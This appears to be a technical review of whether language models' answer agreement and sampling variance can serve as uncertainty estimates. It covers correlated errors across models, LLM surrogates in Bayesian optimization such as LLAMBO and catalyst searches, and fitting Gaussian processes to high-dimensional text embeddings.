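Ding also asked three newer Claude models 48 GPQA questions ten times each. When agreement was at least 0.8, Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 was wrong 36 percent. Opus had the highest average agreement, at 0.94, but was slightly less accurate than Sonnet. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.44 for Opus and 0.74 for Sonnet. The exact rates are uncertain because the samples are small and some GPQA answer keys may be wrong. Still, it seems that agreement can be more useful with newer models but is not yet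 reliable.

The evidence is more favourable for agents, which take a series of actions before answering. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran each of four models ten times on 200 questions that required searching and reading several documents. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and the older Llama 3.1 70B. Accuracy was 82 to 87 percent when the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41 to 65 percent when they followed four or more. Variation between runs also predicted failure better than stated confidence did for all three models on which Mehta compared the two.

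Part of this difference arises because easy questions produce both consistent actions and right answers. After adjustment for difficulty, the relationship between consistency and correctness remained significant for three models but vanished for Claude. Consistency is still useful to a searcher who only wants to know which answers to trust, even if it works by detecting easy questions. The adjustment matters more when all the candidates in a search are about equally hard to predict.

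Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87 or 88 percent for three of the models, 6 to 14 points above a single run, but left 38 to 46 percent of questions unanswered. Gemini's accuracy rose by only about one point. On 5.5 to 10 percent of all questions, the agents took consistent actions but reached a wrong answer. These cases made up 61 percent of Claude's errors and 25 percent of Llama's, which fits the pattern that more consistent models make fewer errors but repeat more of them. Mehta estimates that about 30 percent of the apparent repeated errors on the hardest questions were correct answers that the automatic grading rejected.

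### Comparing different models

Defenders of agreement can accept all this and still argue that a searcher should compare answers from several models, because different models are less likely to repeat the same mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this idea into a measure:

within-model uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

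total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of a set of models

cross-model uncertainty = total uncertainty − within-model uncertainty

If a model answers "Sydney" every time, its within-model uncertainty is 0. If its answers also have an average similarity of 0.4 to those of the comparison set, the total and cross-model uncertainties are both 0.6. Hamidieh and colleagues call the cross-model part epistemic, but it reflects uncertainty about the choice of model, not the uncertainty about untested candidates that a Gaussian process measures.

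Tests of the measure used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Among the 5 percent of answers with the lowest within-model uncertainty, wrong answers had significantly higher cross-model uncertainty than right ones. Taking two answers from each of the five models also gave a better overall uncertainty estimate than taking all ten from one model. Cross-model comparison worked best when a question had a single right answer, as a request for a candidate's score does.

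Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors often differ between models. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6 percent of the time. Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors from 0.73 to 0.83.

Language models share far more errors than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came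 from different companies. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but shared errors on those options would still mislead a searcher who relies on agreement.

These findings are compatible with Tan and colleagues' 9.6 percent. Suppose a second model is wrong on 20 percent of the questions where the first makes a self-consistent error, and half of its wrong answers match the first model's. The two models then share 10 percent of the first model's self-consistent errors. The second model is useful mainly because it gets many of these questions right.

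Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put this more exactly for two models that judge whether claims are true. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. If their errors are independent, the share of false claims that both accept is 4 percent. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.36, the share is 9.8 percent, and at ρ = 0.26 it is 8.2 percent. A model paired with an exact copy of itself would accept the full 20 percent, so adding a different second model helps a lot, but moderately reducing the correlation after that helps only a little.

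The two correlations in this example are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured with one type of probe on 15 open-weight models, for pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. Shared acceptance of false claims was 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With another type of probe, it was 8.4 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. Two models disagreed on only about 40 percent of the more accurate one's errors.

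The second model's accuracy seems to matter more than which family it comes from. When Tan and colleagues tried to detect self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a second model from the same family with 72 billion parameters gave an AUROC of 0.87, and a Llama model with 70 billion gave 0.88. Models with 3 billion parameters gave 0.84 and 0.85, compared with 0.83 without a second model. The best combination with the large Qwen model gave no weight to the original model's probe. But a searcher with access to a much better model would probably do better to use it for the predictions themselves.

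Comparing more models reduces the number of errors on which they all agree, but the majority can still be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so all 15 can have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6 percent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that at least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 GPQA Diamond questions, though all models failed on 5.2 percent of MATH-500. Complete agreement among many models could therefore be strong evidence on some tasks, but a searcher might rarely see it because weak models in the group would also break up agreement on right answers.

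### Rewording the question

An easier alternative is to keep one model and reword the prompt. If a repeated answer depends on incidental wording, a new prompt should change it. The gpt-4.1-mini data give some support for this. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same question and found that the most common answer changed in 40 percent of pairs on GPQA and 82 percent on AIME. On AIME, it changed in 78 percent of pairs even when agreement was 0.84 or more. Sampling again with a single prompt would have missed much of this instability. However, the runs may have differed in ways other than the prompt, and these figures don't show whether wrong answers changed more often than right ones.

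Models can also repeat an error when a question is reworded. Bahuguna describes a different paper by Zhang et al. (2026), in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered financial questions that were each worded in several equivalent ways. About 60 percent of all errors had an agreement of at least 0.8 across the wordings, and 77.7 percent of those were identical in every version. The two models also shared such errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Since both models answered about nine in ten questions correctly, errors with high agreement affected only about 6 percent of questions. A searcher may accept that rate, but rewording would not reduce it much further.

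A searcher can also ask about a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them, and the searcher can tell this without knowing the right answer. For predicted scores, the searcher can ask whether prompt A will score higher than prompt B, and then whether B will score higher than A. Gorbett and colleagues tested this check on claims that two models had both wrongly accepted. Depending on the dataset, both models also accepted the opposite claim in 71 to 98 percent of these cases. Much of this came from a general tendency to answer yes, and correcting for it reduced the range to 30 to 78 percent. The check misses the error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent.

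### Using agreement to allocate effort

Agreement can save computation even when it is a poor guide to correctness. If the first few answers agree, more samples will probably return the same majority answer, right or wrong, so a searcher can stop early with very little loss. In a simulation on existing samples, Ding found that stopping once a consensus formed reduced the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8 without increasing the error rate. Bahuguna drew eight answers and continued to 64 only if fewer than three quarters agreed. This used 63 percent of the samples for Qwen and 71 percent for Llama, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of a full vote.

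Using low agreement to decide when to call a larger model is riskier. Ding simulated a system that passed questions with low agreement to larger versions of gpt-4.1. Its accuracy on GPQA peaked at 36 percent, below the 40 percent from always using gpt-4.1-mini, because the largest model was no better on the questions it received.

In Schneider and colleagues' prompt search, making 50 predictions for each of the 250 candidates would take 12,500 model calls. Early stopping would reduce this to about 4,950 if it worked as well for predicted scores as it did in Ding's simulation. The 7,550 calls saved would be enough for five more real evaluations, in addition to the search's 25.

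## Whether sampling variance can guide a search

Most of the evidence on repeated errors comes from questions with fixed answers. In a search, every trial adds data, so a surrogate's uncertainty has to change from round to round. The variance of a model's predicted scores might not change as it should, even if agreement were a good guide to correctness.

### A language model as surrogate

Liu, Astorga and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization*, built an early system of this kind, called LLAMBO, to tune the settings of machine-learning models. It turns each past trial into a line of text that lists the settings and the accuracy they gave. The prompt contains these lines and a description of the task, and ends with an untested group of settings whose accuracy the model must fill in. The searcher sends the prompt several times and uses the mean of the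 answers as μ and their standard deviation as σ. Nothing needs to be trained or fitted, so after each trial the searcher only adds a line to the prompt.

That new line makes all earlier predictions out of date, and repeating them takes more model calls. In the prompt search of Schneider and colleagues, 240 candidates remain untested in the first round after the opening evaluations, and 226 remain in the fifteenth. Making ten predictions for each untested candidate in every round would take 34,950 model calls, more than the 32,975 that the search's 25 real evaluations take.

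Plain resampling made LLAMBO overconfident. Liu and colleagues suspected that the cause was the order of the past trials, which affects a model's predictions even though it carries no information. They therefore shuffled the trials before each query. The variance of the answers then has two parts:

total variance = average variance within one order + variance of the mean prediction across orders

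Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 0.02 for any fixed order, and the mean prediction varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.04. Plain resampling gives σ = 0.02, and shuffling gives σ = √(0.0004 + 0.0016), or about 0.045. The larger value may be closer to the truth, but the added variance of 0.0016 measures sensitivity to order, which is an irrelevant feature of the prompt, and it would be zero for a Gaussian process. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling has no principled basis in probability theory.

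They tested LLAMBO with GPT-3.5, giving it 5 to 30 past trials and asking it to predict scores for 20 new groups of settings. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a Gaussian process or SMAC, a surrogate that averages many decision trees and estimates uncertainty from how much their predictions differ. Shuffling improved LLAMBO's predictions and uncertainty estimates, but the Gaussian process was still the best calibrated. In complete searches of 25 trials, LLAMBO had the lowest average regret (the shortfall from the best possible score), and its lead was largest in the early rounds.

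*Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov, 2025) repeated the surrogate tests with Llama 3.1 70B. The model's uncertainty estimates were again too small, and the Gaussian process was again the best calibrated. This time SMAC predicted most accurately, and LLAMBO was weaker than both rivals when it had few past trials. Two smaller models, with 27 and 8 billion parameters, gave unstable or invalid predictions. LLAMBO's overconfidence therefore seems to replicate more reliably than its accuracy advantage.

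### Catalysts described as written procedures

The best results for this approach come from chemistry. Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning*, describe each catalyst as a written procedure for making and testing it. Each round of their search works as follows:

1. The language model writes a hypothetical procedure that should have a slightly higher yield than the best one so far.
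2. The searcher retrieves procedures from the pool whose embeddings are close to the hypothetical one but not too close to each other.
3. For each retrieved procedure, the searcher finds the five most similar procedures with measured yields and puts them in a prompt as examples.
4. The model predicts the yield several times. The mean and standard deviation of the answers, weighted by the model's own probabilities, become μ and σ.
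5. An acquisition function picks the procedure to test.

Because of the second step, the model only has to make predictions for a small part of the pool, and embedding distance determines which candidates are included in the search.

The main benchmark was a published dataset of about 12,800 procedures for turning methane into more valuable two-carbon products. Ramos and colleagues ran each search five times with 30 new evaluations, and compared the language models with a Gaussian process on embeddings of the same procedures. These are the average results with the upper confidence bound:

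| Surrogate | Evaluations to reach the top 1% | Final rank in the pool | Final yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 12th | 19.08% |
| Gaussian process on embeddings | 10 | 33rd | 18.19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 | 36th | 18.16% |

Ten random draws would include a top-1-percent procedure only about 10 percent of the time, so all three surrogates were clearly useful. When Ramos and colleagues assigned the yields to procedures at random, the language model did no better than random search. This shows that the model relied on a real relationship between the texts and the yields, though it may have learned part of it from published papers. To reduce that possibility, they also searched about 9,000 alloys using data published after GPT-4o's training cutoff. The language model and the Gaussian process again performed similarly.

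They then used the method to choose real experiments on catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. In a pool of 3,720 candidates, the search found yields above 20 percent within six experiments, which was as close to the thermodynamic limit as they could measure. A second pool had 360,000 candidates and left out several metals already known to work well. Within ten experiments, including two to start the search, the method found catalysts with yields of 18.0 and 17.2 percent. Searches with two different models arrived at the same combination of metals. These experiments did not include a Gaussian process for comparison, and each configuration ran only once, but the result is impressive because the syntheses take several days.

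It is much less clear that the variance helped the search. On the methane data, a greedy rule that ignores σ and tests the highest predicted yield ended with the same procedures, on average, as the upper confidence bound. With GPT-4o, the greedy rule found the best procedure in the whole pool in three of five runs. In the pool of 3,720 catalysts, a greedy search with GPT-4 also passed 20 percent within six experiments. These results are good evidence for the model's predictions, but they would be much the same if its σ were useless.

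The raw σ was also far too small. Ramos and colleagues multiplied it by 5, a factor they fitted on 25 labelled procedures from the methane data and reused for the other tasks. With an upper confidence bound, a searcher could try a larger κ instead, but expected improvement, which they used on the pool of 360,000, needs the correction. Labelling 25 examples to fit the factor would use the entire budget of the prompt search, so the correction is practical only if the factor carries over from another task. They found that it did, but they warn against assuming so in general.

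The scale was wrong, and the search also stayed near the first examples in the prompt when they were too similar to each other. A larger κ did not always make it explore more widely, as one would expect if σ were no larger for unfamiliar procedures than for familiar ones. Ramos and colleagues solved this by starting with two procedures whose embeddings were as far apart as possible, using embedding distance to get the exploration that sampling variance had not provided.

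### Sampled beliefs about hypotheses

Another way to use repeated answers is to measure how much an experiment changes them. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for surprising findings in a dataset without a person supplying a research question. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and asks a language model whether the hypothesis is true before and after showing it the results. With GPT-4o, it asks 30 times at each stage.

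Suppose k of the n answers before the experiment are "true", and k′ of the n answers afterwards. AutoDiscovery represents the model's belief, the probability that the hypothesis is true, with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown probabilities:

before: Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

after: Beta(1 + k + k′, 1 + 2n − k − k′)

The Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how far one has moved from the other. A finding counts as surprising if the mean belief also crosses 0.5. For example, with 24 "true" answers before the experiment and 3 after it, the mean falls from 25/32 (0.78) to 28/62 (0.45), so the finding counts as surprising.

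A tree search then decides which earlier hypothesis to build on, by maximizing

average surprise in the branch + C · √(2 ln N_parent / N)

where N is the number of visits to the branch, N_parent is the number of visits to the branch above it and C sets the amount of exploration. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely visited. It contains visit counts and no sampling variance, so the repeated answers determine the reward for an experiment after it has run, and exploration comes from a different source.

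On 21 datasets, with a budget of 500 hypotheses each, AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29 percent more surprising results than rival search methods. People with graduate degrees in technical fields agreed that 67 percent of its surprising results were surprising. The figure was 11 percent when the reward came from asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising. Comparing the model's answers before and after an experiment thus matches human judgments of surprise much better than asking the model directly. But when Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o4-mini, a greedy search with C = 0 did as well as the full method.

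The standard deviation of the Beta distribution also shouldn't serve as σ for the truth of a hypothesis. It is 0.087 when half of 30 answers are "true" and 0.029 when half of 300 are, although the model has received no new evidence.

The rule also makes it hard to register the correction of a confident error. When the mean belief starts above 0.5, it crosses that threshold only if k + k′ is at most n. If all 30 answers are "true" before the experiment, all 30 must be "false" afterwards to count as a surprise. Missed corrections may be rare in practice, because the model's later answers tend to depend entirely on the results it is shown. Agarwal and colleagues found that the model did not sensibly combine those results with its earlier belief by itself, so they do the updating with an explicit formula.

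### Where the data leave most open

None of these experiments checked directly whether sampling variance is largest where the least is known. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, checked this with simple mathematical functions, for which one can calculate how much uncertainty the data leave. They gave language models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height elsewhere. They tested both separate queries, where each input gets its own prompt, and joint queries, where the model returns the heights for a list of inputs in one answer.

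Their test compares the model's variance with a reference:

1. Draw many curves at random from a known family, such as bell curves.
2. Keep only those that pass through the observed points, within a small tolerance.
3. At each of 41 inputs, compute the variance of the heights of the remaining curves. It is near zero close to an observed point and large where the curves disagree.
4. Ask the model for the height at each input repeatedly and compute the variance of its answers.
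5. Compute the rank correlation between the two variances across the inputs.

A correlation of 1 means that the model's variance puts the inputs in the same order as the reference, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The test ignores scale and measures only the ordering, which is what a search needs most. The reference depends on the family and on how one draws the curves, so it is not the only correct answer, but a good surrogate should at least correlate with it.

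With neutral prompts, the correlation was often weak or negative. A negative correlation is worse for a search than no σ, because the upper confidence bound would then favour the candidates for which the data are already most informative.

Lei and Cooper then added a warning that the problem was underdetermined and that many functions could fit the observations. With separate queries, the warning improved the correlation. Making every answer more variable by the same factor would have left the ranks unchanged, so the warning must have increased variability more for some queries than for others. With joint queries, the warning helped much less. An irrelevant warning, about the colour and smell of food, had little effect on the model's answers.

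This is the most encouraging result for sampling variance, since a searcher can easily add such a sentence. But the tests used curves with one input, and the prompt at least partly specified the family of functions. Someone searching for the best prompt or procedure has no list of all the functions that fit the data, so they can't check whether the warning worked. The size of the effect also differed between models.

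The models also showed biases that more samples would not reveal. When the curve was a bell curve, predictions rarely went above about 1, and the models often placed the peak between the two observed points. If the true peak is higher, or if both points lie on the same side of it, the predictions will be wrong in the same direction every time, which could mislead a search for the peak.

### When new data arrive

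A surrogate also has to update its uncertainty as the search goes on. If measurements are exact, any function that fits six observations also fits the first five, so adding observations can't enlarge the set of functions that fit the data. The gap between the highest and lowest values those functions take at any input therefore can't grow either.

Lei and Cooper showed models 20 observations one at a time and measured their confidence after each, in 300 runs covering six families of functions and five orders of presentation. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the digits of its answer, averaged over 41 inputs, not as the variance of repeated answers. Confidence typically fell at first and then recovered, with the low point coming earlier when the most informative observations came first and later when the least informative did. An observation that contradicted the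 others caused a sudden drop in accuracy, and accuracy recovered least when that observation came near the end. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process with fixed settings fell steadily over the same observations.

The dip is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because a rational learner can become less certain after ruling out possible functions. Suppose a learner gives a 90 percent probability to a function with the value 0.5 at some input, and 5 percent each to functions with the values 0.3 and 0.7. The standard deviation is 0.063. If a new observation rules out the first function, the other two are equally likely, and the standard deviation rises to 0.20. The Gaussian process in the comparison could not have shown such a rise, because with fixed settings its variance doesn't depend on the measured scores.

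The dependence on order is harder to defend. A rational learner ends with the same beliefs whatever order the evidence comes in, but the models could end up with different predictions and confidence from the same 20 observations when they are given in a different order. Two searchers with identical data could therefore rank the untested candidates differently. Shuffling the trials before each query, as in LLAMBO, should average out much of this effect, but it would not make the variance fall at the right candidates.

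### Regret in three searches

Lei and Cooper also tested whether these differences affect the outcome of a search. They ran three experiments, each with ten runs per method, and again measured uncertainty from the probabilities of the digits, so the results are only indirect evidence about sampling variance.

The first experiment used the Branin function, a standard test problem with two inputs. Each search started with five observations and ran for ten rounds of three evaluations. On the original function, GPT-4o with separate queries had lower regret than a Gaussian process, though the prompt never named the function. Lei and Cooper then moved the optima and chose starting points where the new function had almost the same values as the original. GPT-4o's advantage disappeared, which suggests that it had relied on a familiar pattern. Separate queries did better than joint ones, and the warning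 about insufficient data helped on the modified function.

The second experiment tuned ten settings of XGBoost, a program that makes predictions with decision trees, using Qwen3.5-397B as the surrogate. The third used GPT-5.4 to choose the thickness and porosity of a battery electrode in a simulation. Each allowed up to 23 evaluations, from a pool of 128 candidates in the second experiment and 200 in the third. The table gives the average final regret. TPE is a method that compares where good and bad past trials lie.

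| Method | XGBoost settings | Battery design |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, separate queries | 0.0107 | 0.1310 |
| Language model, separate queries with physics advice | not tested | 0.0500 |
| Language model, joint queries | 0.0108 | not tested |
| SMAC3 (decision trees) | 0.0043 | 0.0574 |
| Gaussian process | 0.0087 | 0.2718 |
| TPE | 0.0217 | 0.2284 |
| Random search | 0.0141 | 0.2696 |

On the XGBoost task, separate queries made the fastest progress early, but SMAC3 and the Gaussian process finished ahead. On the battery task, the language model with physics advice did best, finding the optimum in eight of ten runs, compared with six for SMAC3. The advice explained how porosity affects performance at low and high discharge rates and didn't warn about insufficient data, so the improvement probably came from better predictions and is little evidence about uncertainty. The language model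 also had information about what the variables meant, while the other methods had only numbers.

None of the three experiments tested a language model without the uncertainty term, so they can't show how much that term contributed. As in the catalyst searches, the predictions alone may explain most of the success.

In all of Lei and Cooper's experiments, the models answered with a number, without written reasoning. A model that reasons first might find that several curves fit the data and spread its answers accordingly. It might also settle on the same interpretation in every sample, since Althoubi found that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Lei and Cooper's results therefore may not hold for reasoning models.

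### Choosing several candidates at once

Many searches test several candidates in parallel, for example because a laboratory can run a batch overnight. A good batch avoids near-duplicates, since testing one of them reveals most of what the other would. To avoid them, the searcher needs to know how the errors in the predictions are related, which is what covariance measures. For two candidates A and B,

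Var(f(A) − f(B)) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2 Cov(A, B)

Suppose prompts A and B are almost identical, their scores each have σ = 0.10, and the correlation between the scores is 0.95. The standard deviation of the difference between the scores is then 0.032. If the model is queried about each prompt separately, its answers about A are independent of its answers about B, so the covariance is zero by construction and the calculated standard deviation is 0.141. The searcher would conclude that two almost identical prompts could easily have quite different scores.

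Suppose the searcher is choosing a batch from A, B and a third prompt, C, which also has σ = 0.10 but a correlation of only 0.1 with A. In a Gaussian process, testing A would lower the standard deviation at B to 0.031 and leave C's almost unchanged. If the three predicted scores are equal, the batch should contain A and C. Separate queries, however, give all three prompts the same upper confidence bound, so the searcher has no reason to prefer C to B.

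Joint queries provide a covariance, because repeated lists show which scores rise and fall together. But Lei and Cooper found that joint answers fitted the observed points less well and responded less to the warning. Each score in a list also depends on the scores before it, so part of the covariance would reflect the order of the list. Finally, fifty lists of 250 scores give a covariance matrix of rank 49 at most, so many combinations of scores have zero estimated variance, as if they were known exactly.

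The searcher could instead choose A, add its predicted score to the prompt as if it were a real result, and query the model again about the remaining candidates. This requires a new set of queries for every member of the batch. It also works only if the model's variance falls for prompts similar to A, and these experiments don't show that it reliably does.

### Confident underestimates

Self-consistent errors harm a search most when they are underestimates. Suppose a prompt's true score is 0.90, but the model predicts about 0.40 every time, with σ = 0.01. With κ = 2, its upper confidence bound is 0.42. An ordinary prompt with a predicted score of 0.60 and σ = 0.05 has a bound of 0.70. The search will test the ordinary prompt and nearly everything else in the pool first, so it will never reach the best prompt within 25 evaluations.

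Overestimating a prompt's score is much less serious than underestimating it. If the model predicts 0.90 for a prompt whose true score is 0.40, one evaluation reveals the error and the search moves on. Overestimates therefore tend to get corrected, but an underestimate can persist because it keeps the search from testing the prompt.

A larger κ doesn't help, because the ordinary prompt has both the higher predicted score and the higher σ. Multiplying σ by 5, as in the catalyst searches, raises the underestimated prompt's bound only to 0.50. Expected improvement penalizes this prompt even more. If the best score so far is 0.70, the prompt's expected improvement is below 10⁻¹¹ even with the larger σ.

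A Gaussian process on embeddings would not make this particular mistake, because it doesn't use the language model's predictions. If the prompt were far from everything tested, the Gaussian process would predict a score near the average, say 0.60, with a σ near the overall spread of scores, say 0.15. The prompt's bound would then be 0.90, and the search would probably test it.

Defenders of sampling variance can reply that a search doesn't need to find every good candidate. The battery pool had five high-scoring designs among its 200. If a model had a 20 percent chance of confidently underestimating each one, and these errors were independent, it would miss all five only about 0.03 percent of the time. But if one misconception applied to all five, the model would miss them all 20 percent of the time. The bell-curve predictions that rarely rose above 1 suggest that such shared errors are a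 real possibility, and they seem especially likely for candidates that are good for an unfamiliar reason.

Reserving some trials for random candidates offers little protection when the budget is this small. If the prompt search used three of its 15 rounds to test random picks from the 240 untested prompts, it would have about a 6 percent chance of finding at least one of five good ones. Picking three prompts that are far from those already tested might work better, if the good prompts are unlike the rest.

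The model may also correct its predictions as results come in, since each new trial appears in the next prompt. A high score for a similar candidate could raise the prediction of 0.40. But the search must first test a similar candidate, which is unlikely if the model underestimates all of them.

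## Fitting a Gaussian process to text embeddings with few evaluations

A Gaussian process on embeddings avoids the language model's repeated errors, but its σ depends on kernel settings that the searcher has to learn from the same few scores that guide the search. The prompt search of Schneider and colleagues fits a surrogate in 768 dimensions to between 10 and 25 scores.

### Marginal likelihood

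The usual way to fit a Gaussian process is to choose the settings that make the measured scores most probable. The logarithm of that probability is the log marginal likelihood:

ln p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹y − ½ ln |K + τ²I| − (n/2) ln 2π

*Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) describes the first term as the data fit and the second as a complexity penalty. The data fit is low when the measured scores are unlikely under the kernel, for example because two prompts that the kernel treats as similar scored very differently. The complexity penalty favours kernels with high correlations, which allow a narrower range of outcomes.

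Suppose the searcher has scored two prompts and is comparing a short length scale, which makes their scores uncorrelated, with a long one, which gives a correlation of 0.9. The table shows the log marginal likelihood without its constant last term. Scores are in standard deviations from the average and have no measurement noise.

| Scores | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.8 | −0.82 | 0.30 |
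| 1.0 and −0.8 | −0.82 | −7.28 |

The similar scores are about three times as probable under the long length scale, while the different scores are about 640 times less probable. One sharp disagreement between neighbours therefore affects the fit much more than one agreement, and with only a few scores the fitted length scale can depend on a single pair.

Papenmeier and colleagues measured how unstable fitted length scales are. They drew functions with a true length scale of 1 and fitted the length scales to random points 50 times. With few points, the estimates varied much more in 50 dimensions than in 10.

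### One length scale per dimension

The kernel in the earlier formulas has a single length scale, but many implementations fit one for each dimension. The squared distance divided by ℓ² then becomes

Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²

A kernel with a separate length scale for each dimension lets the surrogate ignore dimensions that don't affect the score. This helps when a chemist is adjusting temperature and pressure, but with BERT embeddings it means learning 768 length scales. Schneider and colleagues used this kind of kernel in their plain Gaussian process, which they first fitted to ten scores.

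*Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang, Muthyala and Paulson, 2026) proves that such a fit can't determine all the length scales. The marginal likelihood depends on them only through the scaled distances between evaluated inputs. Ten prompts have 45 pairwise distances, so there are at least 723 independent ways to change the 768 length scales without affecting the likelihood. After 25 evaluations there are 300 distances and at least 468 such ways. The distances outnumber the length scales only after 40 evaluations, and even then the scores might barely constrain some of the length scales.

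These undetermined settings still affect predictions. Suppose there are only two dimensions, and the two evaluated prompts differ by 1 in each. Weights (1/ℓᵢ²) of 1 and 1 give the same scaled squared distance, 2, as weights of 1.9 and 0.1, so both pairs fit the scores equally well. But if an untested prompt differs from the first prompt by 1 in the first dimension only, its correlation with that prompt is 0.61 under the first pair of weights and 0.39 under the second.

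Tang and colleagues recommend using one length scale shared by all dimensions. They tested it on functions whose true length scales differed between dimensions, which should favour separate ones. The shared length scale gave better predictive distributions at every dimension and sample size they report, and it led to better optima in 100-dimensional searches of 1,000 evaluations. Separate length scales did better only when the true ones varied extremely, over a range of up to 199 to 1. A single coordinate of a text embedding rarely has a clear meaning, so a shared length scale seems a sensible default for text.

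### When all distances are nearly equal

Even a single length scale can be hard to set in high dimensions. For two embeddings of length 1,

|x − x′|² = 2 − 2 x·x′

If the embeddings point in random directions, the dot product is a sum of 768 small terms that mostly cancel. It averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. The squared distance therefore averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so all pairs of texts are about equally far apart.

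A length scale of 0.3 gives a correlation of exp(−2/0.18), or about 0.00001, and testing one text reveals nothing about the others. A length scale of 5 gives exp(−2/50), or about 0.96, and all the texts look alike. An intermediate value doesn't solve the problem. If every pair of texts has exactly the same correlation ρ, the variance at an untested text after n noiseless evaluations is

σ² = s² · (1 − nρ² / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

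With s = 1 and 25 evaluations, this gives:

| Length scale | Correlation between any two texts | σ at every untested text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

In each row, the predicted score is also the same for every untested text, and equals the average of the measured scores. Changing the length scale raises or lowers σ for all untested texts equally, but no acquisition function can rank candidates that have the same μ and σ. The distances between real random vectors vary slightly, but not enough to help much. The 25 evaluated vectors span at most 25 of the 768 dimensions, and on average only about 3 percent of a new random vector's squared length lies in that subspace.

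### Where real embeddings lie

Many encoders place real texts in a small part of the embedding space rather than scattering them at random, which helps the search. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that unrelated sentences typically have a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.7 under encoders of the BERT family, which corresponds to squared distances of 1.2 to 0.6. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) found that even the embeddings of single vocabulary tokens had a nonzero average similarity in most of the models it tested.

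This crowding does little harm by itself. Adding the same vector to every embedding leaves the distances between them unchanged, and a shorter length scale can compensate when all distances shrink together. A Gaussian process has trouble when the distances vary little relative to their average, and how much they vary depends on how many directions the embeddings actually use. Random unit vectors in ten dimensions also have an average squared distance of 2, but its standard deviation is 0.63, compared with 0.07 in 768 dimensions. With a length scale of 1, texts whose squared distance is one standard deviation below or above average have correlations of 0.50 and 0.27 in ten dimensions, compared with 0.38 and 0.35 in 768.

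Encoders differ a lot in how evenly they spread variance across directions. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compared 19 of them and found that some concentrate it in a few dominant directions, while those fine-tuned for retrieval and similarity spread it evenly. According to *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), contrastive training, which pulls matching texts together and pushes others apart, makes embeddings more evenly spread, and recent models vary the amount of spread with the task. So an encoder that is good for retrieval isn't necessarily easier to fit a Gaussian process to.

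The candidates in a search also resemble each other more than random texts do. Schneider and colleagues drew 25 sets of worked examples and put each in two different orders, so every prompt in their pool shares its examples with nine others. Suppose the cosine similarities in such a pool range from 0.90 to 0.99, which means squared distances from 0.20 to 0.02. The length scale of 0.3 that was useless for random vectors would now give useful correlations, from 0.33 to 0.89. Because a length scale that suits one pool may not suit another, a searcher should first compute the actual distances between candidates, which takes no evaluations.

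### Noise in the scores

A prompt's measured accuracy also differs from its true accuracy, because the searcher tests it on a finite number of problems. For a true accuracy p and n problems, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of a prompt's measured accuracy can be as large as 0.032 with 250 problems, which may exceed the difference between two good prompts. Suppose two prompts have true accuracies of 0.72 and 0.70. If the searcher tests them on separate sets of 250 problems, the worse prompt will get the higher score about 31 percent of the time. With 1,319 problems each, as in the GSM8K test set, the chance falls to about 13 percent.

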